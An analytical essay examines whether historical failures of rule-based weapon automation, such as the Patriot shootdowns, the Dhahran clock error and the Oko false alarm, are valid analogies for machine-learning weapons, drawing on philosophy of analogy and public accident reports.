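# Whether failures of rule-based weapons automation are valid analogies for machine-learning autonomy

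## Hand-coded and learned weapon software

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can choose and attack targets by itself. Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms* gives a similar definition, which covers weapons that armed forces have owned for decades. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), counts the US Navy's Aegis and the US Army's Patriot among them, and notes that people have often debated lethal autonomous weapons as if they were entirely a future issue.

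When people in this debate draw on the past, they tend to reason from a few well-known failures, those of Aegis, Patriot and the Soviet warning system Oko, to the weapons now under development. All three systems ran on rule-based automation, which is software whose decisions follow conditions and thresholds written by engineers. Newer weapons increasingly recognise targets with learned models, whose decisions follow numerical parameters fitted to example data. Whether the old failures are a good guide to these weapons depends partly on what changes when a learned model replaces a written rule.

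### Three older systems

Aegis is a warship combat system made up of a radar, computers and the missiles they direct. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, Bode and Watts (2021) describe a worry in the 1970s that reaction times and firepower no longer matched the threat from the air. Navies were the most worried, because Soviet-supplied missile boats had sunk the Israeli destroyer Eilat in 1967. The US Navy built Aegis to track many aircraft and missiles at once and shoot down those that endangered the ship or its group. In 1988 an Aegis cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner.

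Patriot does a similar job on land. *Operations and Training Patriot* (Department of the Army, 1987), a field manual for its crews, describes it as the first American air-defence artillery weapon to be fully automated and driven by software. In each firing battery, the only crewed post during a battle was a truck-mounted shelter with two consoles for the operators. The manual deals with defence against aircraft, but software upgrades in the late 1980s let Patriot engage short-range ballistic missiles too. In *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue*, Watts and Bode (2021) link that change to a higher level of automation, since a missile engagement leaves too little time for a person to take part in every step. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft by mistake. The military term for a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces is fratricide.

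The Soviet Union built Oko ("eye" in Russian) to give early warning of a nuclear attack. Its satellites looked past the edge of the Earth towards the American missile fields, so that the hot exhaust of a rising missile would stand out against black space. Computers on the ground processed the signals and raised the alarm. The system did not fire weapons, and officers then had to judge whether to report an attack. In 1983, Oko falsely warned of American missile launches.

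### From radar contact to launch

When a Patriot radar of the late 1980s picked up something flying towards an airfield, a chain of fairly small decisions followed. The Department of the Army's manual sets out most of them.

Software first steers the radar beam through an assigned sector of sky and counts an echo as an object only if it passes thresholds that separate real objects from clutter such as hillsides. The computer then opens a track, a running record of the object's position, speed and identity. The battery reports the track to its battalion, where another computer compares it with tracks from other batteries and merges those that seem to belong to the same object. The software also follows written rules when the battalion's file fills up, discarding the least threatening tracks until there is room again.

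The next step is an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. If an aircraft gives a valid reply in the secure mode, Mode 4, the computer labels the track a "true friend", even if an operator has already labeled it something else. The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence of an aircraft's identity, because an airliner carries no military codes and a friendly aircraft's equipment may be broken.

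The system must therefore classify the object from its behaviour. In an air-defence system, the classifier, the part that assigns objects to categories, must infer the kind of object (aircraft, cruise missile or ballistic missile) from its speed, altitude, heading and angle of descent, and must also identify whose it is.

The 1987 manual describes a points system for the second of these. Before the battle, the crew enters criteria: corridors that friendly aircraft should use, zones they should avoid, regions from which friends or enemies are likely to come, and a speed limit for friendly traffic. A track gains points when it meets a friendly criterion and can lose them when it breaks a rule, for example by entering a prohibited zone or jamming the radar. Every few seconds the computer totals the points and compares them with thresholds to label the track "friend", "assumed friend", "unknown"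 or "hostile". Crews cannot alter the point values, but they can switch between three complete sets of them, for peacetime, heightened alert and war, so the same aircraft on the same path might be labelled differently depending on which set is in use.

A hostile label does not by itself release a missile. Commanders also assign each area a weapons control status, and the software applies it as follows:

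| Status of the area | Tracks the system may engage automatically |
|---|---|
| Weapons hold | None |
| Weapons tight | Hostile |
| Weapons free | Hostile and unknown |

Tracks with any of the friend labels are never eligible. An operator can still engage a hostile track by hand in a "hold" area.

The software then ranks the eligible tracks by threat and places them in a queue. The Army left the weights it used for this out of the unclassified manual, but *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US military specification for technical manuals, lists the factors as the threat's position relative to the defended zone, its identity, and its course, speed and altitude. Finally, a launcher fires. According to *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of a later Army manual, the ground computer steers the missile near the target, the missile's own seeker picks up the target, and the system arms a proximity fuse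 at the right moment.

A learned classifier would fit at the points in this chain where software turns measurements into a label. It could separate aircraft from clutter at the detection stage, identify what an object is or whose it is, or help to rank threats. It would be of little use at other steps. An IFF code is either valid or not, and the weapons control status is an order, which an army would presumably still want to issue itself. So a future Patriot might contain a learned model and still look much like the old one to its operator.

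### Manual, semi-automatic and automatic

Patriot crews set the identification and engagement modes separately. An operator must label each track in manual identification mode, while the points system does this in automatic mode. The Army preferred automatic identification because it believed that well-chosen criteria would label tracks faster and more consistently, leaving the crew free to handle unusual cases.

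For engagement, the semi-automatic mode gives the operator a ranked queue of targets, and nothing launches until a person presses the button for a particular target. In automatic mode, the system engages targets in queue order while the operators monitor it. They can override it or engage a target of their own choosing. Bode and Watts divide air-defence modes into manual and automatic, and they count any mode in which the operator authorises the launch as manual, so the Army's "semi-automatic" mode counts as manual under their definition. An operator who authorises the launch is commonly called "in the loop", and one who supervises and can only intervene is "on the loop".

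Aegis crews have a comparable range of control options. They can conduct an engagement manually, or let the computers prepare it and decide for themselves whether to fire. They can also activate preset conditions, and the ship then fires at any track that meets them unless someone stops it.

Patriot has an automatic mode because its crews have little time to intercept a missile. In *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, Bertuccelli (2004) allowed about 20 seconds to detect a missile launch, 10 to 60 seconds for the crew to verify the threat, and 20 seconds to select a launcher and load the data. These figures come from an MIT class presentation, so they are only a rough guide. An Iraqi al-Samoud missile was in the air for three or four minutes, so a crew that took the full minute to verify the threat would have used between two fifths and just over half of the flight before launching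 its own missile.

### A written rule beside a learned one

A toy example with invented numbers shows how hand-coded and learned logic work. In it, a system has to separate ballistic missiles from aircraft using only speed *v* in metres per second and angle of descent *d* in degrees.

An engineer might write this rule:

> If *v* > 1,000 and *d* > 30, label the track a missile.

A learned classifier for the same job could have this form:

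> Score = 0.004 × *v* + 0.05 × *d*. If the score is above 6, label the track a missile.

The engineers collected past tracks, attached the correct label to each, and ran a fitting procedure to find the weights 0.004 and 0.05 rather than choosing them by hand. The procedure starts from arbitrary weights, scores all the examples, measures how far the results are from the correct labels, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats the scoring and adjustment many times, until the weights settle. The same procedure can set the threshold of 6, or a person can set it afterwards, depending on whether missed missiles or false alarms seem worse.

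The two classifiers agree on most tracks but disagree on some near their decision boundaries. An object at 900 m/s descending at 60 degrees is too slow for the written rule, but it scores 3.6 + 3.0 = 6.6, so the learned classifier labels it a missile. An object at 1,050 m/s and 32 degrees satisfies the rule, but its score of 4.2 + 1.6 = 5.8 is too low for the learned classifier to label it a missile.

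An engineer can tell from the written rule that an object slower than 1,000 m/s will never be labeled a missile, whatever else it does. Someone also chose each threshold, presumably for a reason, and a reviewer can ask whether that reason was good.

The toy classifier can also be inspected, up to a point. Dividing one weight by the other shows that each extra degree of descent lowers the speed required for a missile classification by 12.5 m/s. In a vertical dive, the required speed is only 375 m/s, not much above the speed of sound, so the classifier could label a fast jet in a very steep dive as a missile. This result comes from a formula fitted to examples that may have included no such dive, rather than from an engineer's decision. Finding out why the weights have these values requires going back to the examples.

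An engineer can do this in an afternoon with two weights, but modern learned models may have millions, and they often take in raw images or radar returns instead of simple quantities like speed. An engineer can print out every weight and still be unable to say what any one of them does. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that deep learning, the technique behind most such models, often has problems with transparency and explainability. He was commenting on a revised Pentagon directive that now calls for technologies that the relevant personnel can audit and explain.

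Rule-based and learned software differ in where their numbers came from, so a weighted sum alone does not identify a learned model. Patriot's identification software compared a weighted sum of points with thresholds, but it was rule-based because people set the points.

### Autonomy is a separate question

How much a machine does without a person is a separate question from whether its software was hand-coded or learned from data. Public debate often confuses the two, partly because the term "artificial intelligence" is used so loosely. Bode and Watts quote the director of the US Missile Defense Agency, who said in 2019 that many American weapons from 15 or 20 years earlier contained artificial intelligence. That may be true under some definitions, but we cannot tell from his remark whether any of those systems had been trained on data.

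Autonomy is much older than learned models. CNAS (2021) starts its history of American weapons with autonomous functions in May 1943, with an air-dropped torpedo nicknamed Fido that used underwater microphones to find German submarines and home in on them. A learned model, meanwhile, can have very little autonomy, as when it only marks vehicles in a photograph for an analyst who decides what to do next. Patriot used the same hand-written logic in both its automatic and semi-automatic modes, but had more autonomy in automatic mode. American policy also distinguishes AI from autonomy. DoD's *Autonomy in weapon systems*, the Pentagon directive that Scharre was discussing, sets conditions for the use of AI in both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

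Whether the lesson of an accident applies to machine-learning weapons depends on what caused the accident. If a crew had too little time to stop a wrong launch, the lesson may concern autonomy and could apply to any weapon that fires as quickly, whether its software was hand-coded or learned. If the accident began with a badly chosen threshold, the lesson is about written rules, and applying it to learned models requires further argument.

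Real systems also mix the two kinds of software. A learned model might label an object while written rules determine whether the label permits a launch. Rules can also come first, as in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026), a research paper on recognising when another aircraft is moving to attack. Its method uses three rules from fighter pilots' doctrine, one of which is that the distance between the two aircraft is shrinking. The software calculates the fraction of a short period during which each rule holds, then passes these fractions to a decision tree, a branching series of tests that engineers commonly fit to data. The rules therefore supply the classifier's inputs but do not determine the label themselves.

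Outsiders often cannot tell how much of the software in a weapon already in service is hand-coded and how much is learned. Watts and Bode warn that manufacturers and governments keep many capabilities secret, and that what they publish about automation can be vague or contradictory. When the Dutch navy's Goalkeeper, a last-ditch gun against incoming missiles, was modernised in the 2010s, its manufacturer, Thales, advertised "new algorithms". Watts and Bode could not establish the technical details, and the phrase could equally describe a learned model or better hand-written rules.

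## The argument from past failures and how to test it

People who write about autonomous weapons often move from the older accidents to newer systems without setting out the steps in between. In full, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. An older weapon system failed because of some cause, C.
2. Weapons with learned models have C too, or something relevantly like it.
3. No difference between the two kinds of system breaks the link from C to the failure.
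4. We should therefore expect similar failures in weapons with learned models.

This is an argument by analogy from a known source case, such as Patriot in 2003, to a new target case, such as an air-defence battery with a learned classifier.

The main difficulty is deciding what C was. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, lists three things that went wrong when a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet. The software labelled the jet an anti-radiation missile (a missile that homes in on radars), the IFF system failed to identify it as friendly, and the operator accepted the label and authorised the launch. Any of these could be C. An IFF failure doesn't depend on how engineers built the classifier, so it could contribute just as easily to a shootdown by a learned system. If C is the operator's trust in the label, we need to know whether people trust a learned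 model's labels in the same way. If C is the wrong label itself, we need a reason to think a learned model would also mistake a jet for a missile.

How broadly we describe C also matters. If C is "the system met a situation its designers had not prepared for", many failed machines had it, and the Patriot case adds little to what we already knew. If C is one particular threshold in the 2003 software, no learned model has it. A useful description is between these two, and specific enough that an investigator could have looked for C and not found it.

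### Why causes matter more than resemblance

Patriot has a lot in common with a future air-defence weapon that uses a learned classifier. Both have a radar, fire missiles and leave their crews very little time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), treating each similarity as adding a little support to the conclusion, much as John Stuart Mill did in the nineteenth century, justifies far too much.

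One of the encyclopedia's counterexamples compares swans with lines. "Has the same colour as" among swans is much like "has the same length as" among lines. In both cases, everything matches itself, matching holds in both directions, and if one thing matches a second and the second matches a third, the first matches the third. Swans of the same colour tend to live in groups, but nobody would conclude that lines of the same length do too, because these similarities have no bearing on that conclusion.

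Some similarities even count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps they could live on Mars. Ancient Mars was warmer than present-day Mars, and so less like Antarctica. But cold makes life harder, so the microbes are a better argument for life on ancient Mars. The same is true of Oko's false alarm in 1983. A new warning system with an officer between the alarm and the decision would resemble Oko more closely than a system without one. But the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, may be the reason the alarm went no further, so this resemblance makes a disaster less likely.

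The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a better test in 1966. She distinguished horizontal relations, which are similarities between the source and the target, from vertical relations, which hold within one case, as when one property causes another. This is one version of the Patriot analogy in the layout she used:

| Source case: Patriot in 2003 | Target case: a battery with a learned classifier |
|---|---|
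| The crew has little time to check a label | The crew has little time to check a label |
| The software sometimes gives a wrong label | The software sometimes gives a wrong label |
| The label comes from written rules | The label comes from fitted weights |
| The crew approves an attack on a friendly aircraft | The crew may do the same (inferred) |

Counting similarities across the rows gives two matches and one mismatch. Hesse's test starts with identifying what caused the bottom entry in the left-hand column. The mismatch in the third row does not matter if a wrong label and a lack of time were enough to cause the shootdown, but it might matter a great deal if the crew approved the attack partly because they believed that written rules do not produce mistakes.

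Hesse required the vertical relations to be causal. She also required that the target not be known to lack any essential property of the source. For example, scientists once reasoned about heat by comparing it to a flowing fluid. In her view, the comparison became unacceptable once they learned that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

The encyclopedia describes both conditions as slightly too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, such as its colour and crooked path, and guessed that metal points would attract lightning too. He was right, although he knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction to metal points. What counts as essential also depends on the conclusion being drawn. The philosopher Paul Bartha therefore proposed two looser conditions. The source case must show a clear connection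 between the known similarities and the feature in question, and the target must have no critical difference that would stop the same connection from holding there. In weapons accidents the connection is nearly always causal, so Bartha's conditions and Hesse's are much the same here. Neither version works as a formula, and Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that no universal formula exists.

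Two systems can therefore support one analogy and not another, so it makes little sense to ask whether Patriot in general is like a learned weapon. The difference between program code and fitted weights is also a weak objection to an analogy. In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) defines two cases as analogous when the same system of relations holds in both, whether or not the things related are similar.

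Even a good analogy often shows only that a hypothesis deserves investigation, without making it probable to any particular degree. Franklin ended his list with "Let the experiment be made." The fourth line of the argument above, that we should *expect* similar failures, is therefore rather strong. The two Patriot shootdowns are a reason to test whether a learned classifier would mistake a friendly jet for a missile, but nobody could work out from them how often it would.

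### How different authors use the old cases

Scharre's candidate for C is complexity. As a system gains more parts and code, its operators find it harder to predict what it will do, so they are more likely to use it in conditions where it fails. He illustrates this with the Patriot shootdowns and the Oko alarm, among other cases, and argues that neural networks and complex rule-based systems "share a common problem". Both can be so opaque that trained users, or even the designers, do not foresee a failure. He draws partly on normal accident theory, which holds that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. *Machine Failing* (2024) also draws lessons from past military software, but puts more weight on how armed forces buy and develop it.

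This is a causal argument that does not require rule-based systems and neural networks to make the same mistakes, but its evidence about learned models is thin. Scharre relies mainly on a 2015 study in which image classifiers labelled pictures that looked like static or wavy lines as animals or other objects with more than 99.6% confidence. The study is more than ten years old and did not involve weapons.

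Scharre's main conclusion is about autonomy rather than learning, so it applies to both rule-based and machine-learning weapons. Patriot's crews could stop the system after a mistake, but a fully autonomous version might have kept firing at friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles.

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) applies the same two cases to nuclear weapons. The paper uses "autonomous system" to mean a rule-based one unless it specifies otherwise. It treats machine learning separately, as a technology with its own weaknesses that was not yet mature enough for nuclear operations. Most of its argument therefore runs from old rule-based systems to new ones, and a reader who takes it as a warning about learned models is making an additional inference.

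They do take that step in one case, warning of a surprise nuclear attack. A computer that gives such a warning has to recognise the preparations for an attack, and there are no data on what those look like. Engineers cannot write good rules because they do not know which signs matter, and a learned model has no examples to learn from. At best, the model could report that something unusual was going on. Both kinds of software would share this cause of failure, but the 1983 alarm is not a very good example of it. Sunlight reflecting off clouds set off that alarm, and engineers could have gathered data on sunlight and clouds without waiting for a war.

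Another of their points applies better to the Oko case. The satellite had detected a flash, but Petrov's screen read "launch" and "missile strike". The display presented an interpretation as if it were a measurement, and operators would be prone to confuse the two if a learned classifier used the same display.

In Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the journalist Kelsey Atherton uses Patriot's trouble in telling friend from foe to illustrate how hard it is to get accurate training data. But Patriot's classifier had no training data. The analogy can still work if C is a mismatch between the conditions the designers expected and those the weapon met, since engineers can build wrong expectations into a rule or a data set. In 2003 the Army had expected heavy missile attacks, but its batteries spent most of their time under friendly aircraft.

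Branko Ruzic, a defence analyst, explicitly extends the lesson of the Tornado shootdown to machine learning in *Algorithmic Fratricide*, a December 2025 essay in Small Wars Journal. "The mechanics are different, but the lesson is the same," he writes, because a fault that engineers once put into a machine can now sit in its training data and weights. He gives a plausible but invented example in which allied soldiers are driving a Soviet-made T-72 tank, and a model trained only on examples of such tanks in enemy hands labels it hostile with 89% confidence.

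Ruzic also thinks learned models are worse because a faulty one would fail at every site that ran it, whereas he says the 2003 failure was confined to one battery's identification system. This contrast is doubtful. Scharre points out that identical systems are likely to share any software flaw, whoever or whatever produced it. The day after the Tornado shootdown, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to his aircraft, and Patriot units had repeatedly "shot down" friendly aircraft in training. A learned model might still spread a fault faster, for instance if an army could update every site overnight, but Ruzic would need to argue for that separately.

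### Two grounds for rejecting the comparison

The distinction between automatic and autonomous weapons could be a reason to reject the analogy altogether. *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, says that people confuse the two. It describes automatic weapons, such as mines and traditional homing missiles, as performing specific functions in sequence and unable to deviate from their purpose, which makes their behaviour deterministic and therefore predictable. If Patriot is an automatic weapon, its accidents might have little relevance to weapons with more freedom.

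However, deterministic software gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, even if nobody foresaw what that output would be. Learned models can be deterministic too. A classifier with fixed weights, like the toy one that scored speed and angle of descent, gives the same track the same score every time. Determinism therefore doesn't distinguish the old systems from the new ones and can't be what makes the analogy invalid.

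Crootof (2018), a legal scholar, objects more broadly that analogies between autonomous weapon systems and ordinary weapons, human combatants, child soldiers and animals all misrepresent legally important traits. Comparing these systems to ordinary weapons, for example, plays down their capacity for independent action. She grants that the analogies have other uses, including spotting dangers. Her objection concerns who is responsible and which rules apply, so someone could accept it and still learn from Patriot how a crew comes to approve a wrong target.

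### "If simple rules failed, opaque models will fail more"

Scharre calls complexity an even harder problem in neural networks than in rule-based systems. A similar but stronger argument is that if engineers could not make simple, readable rules safe, they have even less chance with a model that nobody can read. This argument depends on the extra premise that software becomes less reliable as it becomes less readable.

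The space shuttle's software supports the premise. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code. At that rate, the shuttle's roughly 500,000 lines would have contained 7,500 to 25,000 errors. He says NASA got the number down to zero by having teams of engineers go through the code, which was very labour-intensive. They could do this because people can read code and argue about it line by line, which nobody can do with a million fitted weights. Even with code, though, the method does not scale well. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, and at the best rates Scharre gives for rigorous testing (0.1 to 0.5 errors per thousand lines), it would still have 2,000 to 10,000 errors.

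Image recognition is evidence against the premise. Engineers spent decades trying to write rules for recognising everyday objects in photographs, with little success. In 2016, Scharre reported that neural networks did it about as well as people most of the time. For that task, the unreadable software was much more reliable than the rules. But networks of this kind also misclassified static as animals. A network can therefore be right more often than a set of rules while its errors are harder for users to predict, and a weapon's accuracy and predictability both matter.

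Calling rule-based systems "simple" is also a problem. In 2007, eight F-22 fighters lost their navigation, fuel subsystems and some of their communications when they crossed the international date line. An engineer could presumably have read any line of the code responsible, and the date line's location was well known, but testing had not revealed the fault. Patriot was not simple either. Each rule in its points system was easy to follow, but a track's label depended on many rules at once.

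The stronger argument is therefore reasonable where the past failure happened because someone could not work out what the software would do. In other cases the rule was clear but bad, and a model fitted to good examples might have done better.

### A few famous accidents

All these arguments depend on knowing what caused the old failures, and the causes of some of the best-known ones are not well established. The Army's investigation of the 2003 shootdowns was internal, and accounts of the second one, in which a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, contradict each other. In Scharre's version, the battery detected a ballistic missile that did not exist, and the operator switched the battery to "ready" without realising or remembering that in its current mode this amounted to an order to fire. Scharre got part of this account from personal correspondence with John Hawley, an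 Army researcher. Three years later, Horowitz and colleagues, Scharre among them, wrote that people had kept the final decision to fire in both shootdowns. Atherton, citing a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, also says the operator approved the system's recommendation without checking it independently.

C was confusion about the system's mode if the earlier version is right, and too much trust in the machine if the later one is. Each would raise a different worry about a new weapon. Scharre adds that investigators still could not explain why the missile hit the F/A-18. Atherton dates the Tornado shootdown to 22 March, Ruzic to 23 March and Scharre to 24 March. Time zones may account for some of the disagreement, and the date does not affect the argument, but the discrepancy suggests that people often retell the case without checking the records.

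The selection of cases is also a problem. Bode and Watts studied human operators in air defence using the Patriot shootdowns and the loss of three airliners: Iran Air 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines 17 in 2014 and a Ukrainian airliner in 2020. Nobody can hide the loss of an airliner, but if the software mislabels a track and the crew notices in time, the public will probably never hear of it. The famous cases are therefore the ones in which every safeguard failed, plus a few near misses like Oko that came out later.

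Causes are hard to identify from past failures because we rarely see the systems that had the suspected cause and did not fail. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Army investigators found excessive trust in automation throughout the Patriot community in 2003. But if crews everywhere trusted the system too much, that trust cannot by itself explain why one battery shot down the Tornado while most of the other 60 or so in Iraq shot down no friendly aircraft. Excessive trust may well have been necessary for the accident, but something else must have been different about that battery or that day.

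The failure rate depends on what we count. Patriot batteries carried out 11 engagements during the invasion, and two of them hit friendly aircraft, which is 18%. Army investigators called that unacceptable. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. We can use the first rate to judge how far to trust a decision to fire, and the second to judge how dangerous it was for a pilot to fly. Anyone who compares Patriot's record with a learned system's would have to use the same measure for both.

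### Three possible verdicts

One accident can have several causes, so the comparison needs a separate verdict for each. If the evidence about either system is poor, that verdict can only be provisional.

A past failure is a valid analogy for machine-learning systems if its cause can also occur in them and nothing about them makes the failure much more or less likely. The faulty identification friend or foe (IFF) link is probably an example.

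An analogy with a past failure understates the risk if the cause of that failure is stronger in learned systems, or if learned systems can also fail in a way the old system could not. A classifier that labels a picture of static as an animal with near-total confidence may be failing in such a way.

An argument from a past failure overstates the risk of learned systems if they lack the cause of that failure or if something about them weakens its effect. For example, a Patriot system misclassified a British Tornado jet as a missile. Citing that error would overstate the risk if a model trained on enough radar tracks of jets and missiles could reliably tell the two apart.

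## Whether hand-coded logic was predictable in practice

In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), the arms-control researcher Pavel Podvig describes a common worry that we don't normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so we can't be certain they are correct. This implies a contrast with older software, whose workings somebody did know. If that knowledge let people predict what Patriot or Oko would do, we can learn little from those cases about the surprises that learned models bring. If the old systems surprised their users anyway, unpredictability is a cause of failure in both kinds of software.

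### What "predictable" can mean

A deterministic system is guaranteed to produce the same output only if both its input and its internal state are the same, and learned models can be deterministic too. A system is predictable in principle if an expert with the code and enough time could work out what it will do in a given situation, and predictable in practice if the people who rely on it can work this out beforehand with the time and knowledge they have.

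A deterministic computer can treat an identical missile differently after running for four days than after running for one hour, because its internal state, the numbers held in its memory, has changed.

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) calls a system predictable if it does what we expect and understandable if it does so for intelligible reasons. He also asks how much of each a weapon needs in a particular instance of use. Predictability depends on whose expectations are used, since a programmer, a general and a crew member may expect quite different things from the same machine. For Article 36, a group that campaigns for limits on weapons, the users' expectations are the ones that matter, because users are responsible for using a system appropriately in a specific setting. The group argues that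 predictability is lost when users don't understand a system well enough.

### The Patriot clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. It also wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. A Patriot battery guarding the nearby air base did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer converted time.

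When the radar picked up something that might be a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would be next. The system then processed echoes only from the range gate, a window around that spot. If an object appeared there, the system counted it as a confirmed Scud; otherwise, the battery had no target to fire at.

The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, so it reached 36,000 after an hour. To predict a position, the software had to convert this count to seconds by multiplying it by 0.1. But 0.1 has no finite form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals. In binary it is 0.000110011…, with 0011 repeating forever. The computer stored numbers in 24 bits, so it had to cut off the remaining digits.

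GAO gives the resulting errors but not the loss at each tick. Its figures match a cut after 23 binary places (the remaining bit presumably held the sign), and the arithmetic is then short:

> 0.1 × 2²³ = 838,860.8, of which the computer keeps 838,860
>
> Loss per tick = 0.8 ÷ 2²³ ≈ 0.0000000954 seconds
>
> 100 hours = 3,600,000 ticks
>
> 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours. GAO lists how far the window had moved by then and at several earlier points:

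| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) | Shift as a share of the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The 20% in the last column comes from Israeli military measurements, and the 50% is GAO's extrapolation from them. The other three values extend the same straight line. Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%, so the battery had been unable to track one for about 80 hours.

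Two details of the account don't quite fit. A shift of 687 metres in 0.3433 seconds implies a missile travelling at about 2,000 metres a second, but GAO's text gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour, or about 1,680 metres a second. At that speed the shift would be about 575 metres, which is still far too much. It is also unclear why the error mattered, since the prediction depends on the time between two moments, and equal errors in both times would have cancelled. The full third of a second must have affected only one of them, and GAO does not explain how.

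The software was deterministic and, in principle, predictable. GAO's staff checked the Army's findings by reviewing the computer's design, the programs and selected machine instructions, and an engineer could have done the same multiplication ten years earlier.

The people who relied on the battery did not foresee the failure. The Army had built Patriot to fight in Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and to move on after a few hours. Under those conditions the flaw hardly mattered, because after four hours the clock would be off by 0.014 seconds, during which the fastest of those targets would travel about 9 metres. In Saudi Arabia the batteries mostly stayed in one place, and their targets flew more than twice as fast.

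People found the fault by measuring the system in use, not by reading the code. Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders decided against portable ones because they thought these might shut the system down unexpectedly. Evidently they did not feel able to predict how their own weapon would react to a recorder. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and on 11 February they told the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, about the 20% shift after eight hours.

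The time limit is then simple to calculate. A shift of 20% in eight hours is 2.5% an hour, which reaches 50% after 20 hours. Army officials changed the software but did not calculate this limit, because they assumed that other crews weren't running their batteries for eight hours or more. On 21 February the Project Office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the window, without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in about a minute and a half, but the crew had no figure for how long the system could run before it needed a restart. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

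By mid-February, engineers in Alabama could predict the fault, but the crew in Dhahran, who were using the same code, could not. The same could easily happen in an army that fields a learned model. Its developers may know of conditions in which the model does badly, but that knowledge helps a crew only if someone passes it on in a form the crew can use.

The analogy is limited because the Patriot battery at Dhahran failed to fire, while critics of autonomous weapons mostly fear an attack on the wrong target. That fear needs its own evidence, and the false missile tracks that Patriot crews saw in 2003 are a closer example. Dhahran supports the claim that fully deterministic, hand-written software can surprise an army that has owned it for years, but it is very weak evidence of how often such a surprise would cause a weapon to kill friendly troops or civilians.

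### Sunlight on the clouds

Oko's false alarm on 26 September 1983 was an error in the other direction, since the system reported an attack that wasn't happening.

*History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) explains that Soviet satellites watched for missiles past the edge of the Earth because their infrared and visible-light sensors could not pick out a missile against the ground. To get this view, the Soviet Union put them into elongated orbits that rose from about 600 kilometres to 39,700 kilometres and back twice a day. Each satellite had the right angle on the American missile fields for about six hours in every 24, so continuous coverage required at least four satellites.

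The designers made room for nine satellites. According to Podvig, they mainly wanted several satellites to watch the same missile fields at once, so that direct sunlight or reflections from clouds would be less likely to blind all of them together. So they knew that sunlight on clouds could interfere with the sensors, but they seem to have thought of it mainly as something that might hide a real launch. In 1983 it caused false alarms.

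Sunlight can cause a false alarm because it contains the same infrared and visible light as the glow of a rocket motor. A strong reflection at the edge of the Earth appears to the sensor as a bright spot roughly where a rising missile would be, and the software has to tell the two apart. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that, shortly after midnight in Moscow, the Sun, a satellite and the missile fields lined up so that they maximised the light reflected from high clouds. A press account in the AI Incident Database identifies the satellite as Cosmos 1382. The monitors in the command bunker showed five missiles, but the Soviet ground radars showed none. Podvig attributes the alarm to software that could not properly handle reflections of the Sun.

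This explanation is plausible but less certain than the one for Dhahran. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) trace the alarm to an alignment close to the autumn equinox, with clouds acting as mirrors. They call this speculation based on their own analysis. Podvig's later article refers readers to Forden for the details, so the two accounts are not really independent. Neither includes the code or a record of what the sensor measured that night.

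Oko also complicates the idea that hand-coded logic is predictable in principle. Astronomers can calculate the positions of the Sun and a satellite years ahead, and a programmer with the code could presumably have said how bright a reflection had to be and how long it had to last to set off the alarm. But nobody could have known the cloud cover over the American missile fields a year in advance. At most, an expert could have given a useful warning that the alarm would go off on some night when the geometry and the weather were both bad, without being able to say which night.

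It is hard to tell whether anyone in the Soviet programme made such a forecast. PBS leaves open whether the effect was a complete surprise, and adds that this may have been the first time the alignment had occurred since the system became operational. Oko had gone on combat duty only in 1982, after years of trouble with software and spacecraft. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) finds that false alarms are more common early in the life of a new warning system. An officer in 1983 therefore had good reason to expect false alarms from Oko, even if nobody had told him that clouds could cause them.

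### How much testing can show

More testing might have revealed these faults in time where reading the code did not, but testing has a limit that applies equally to rule-based software and learned models.

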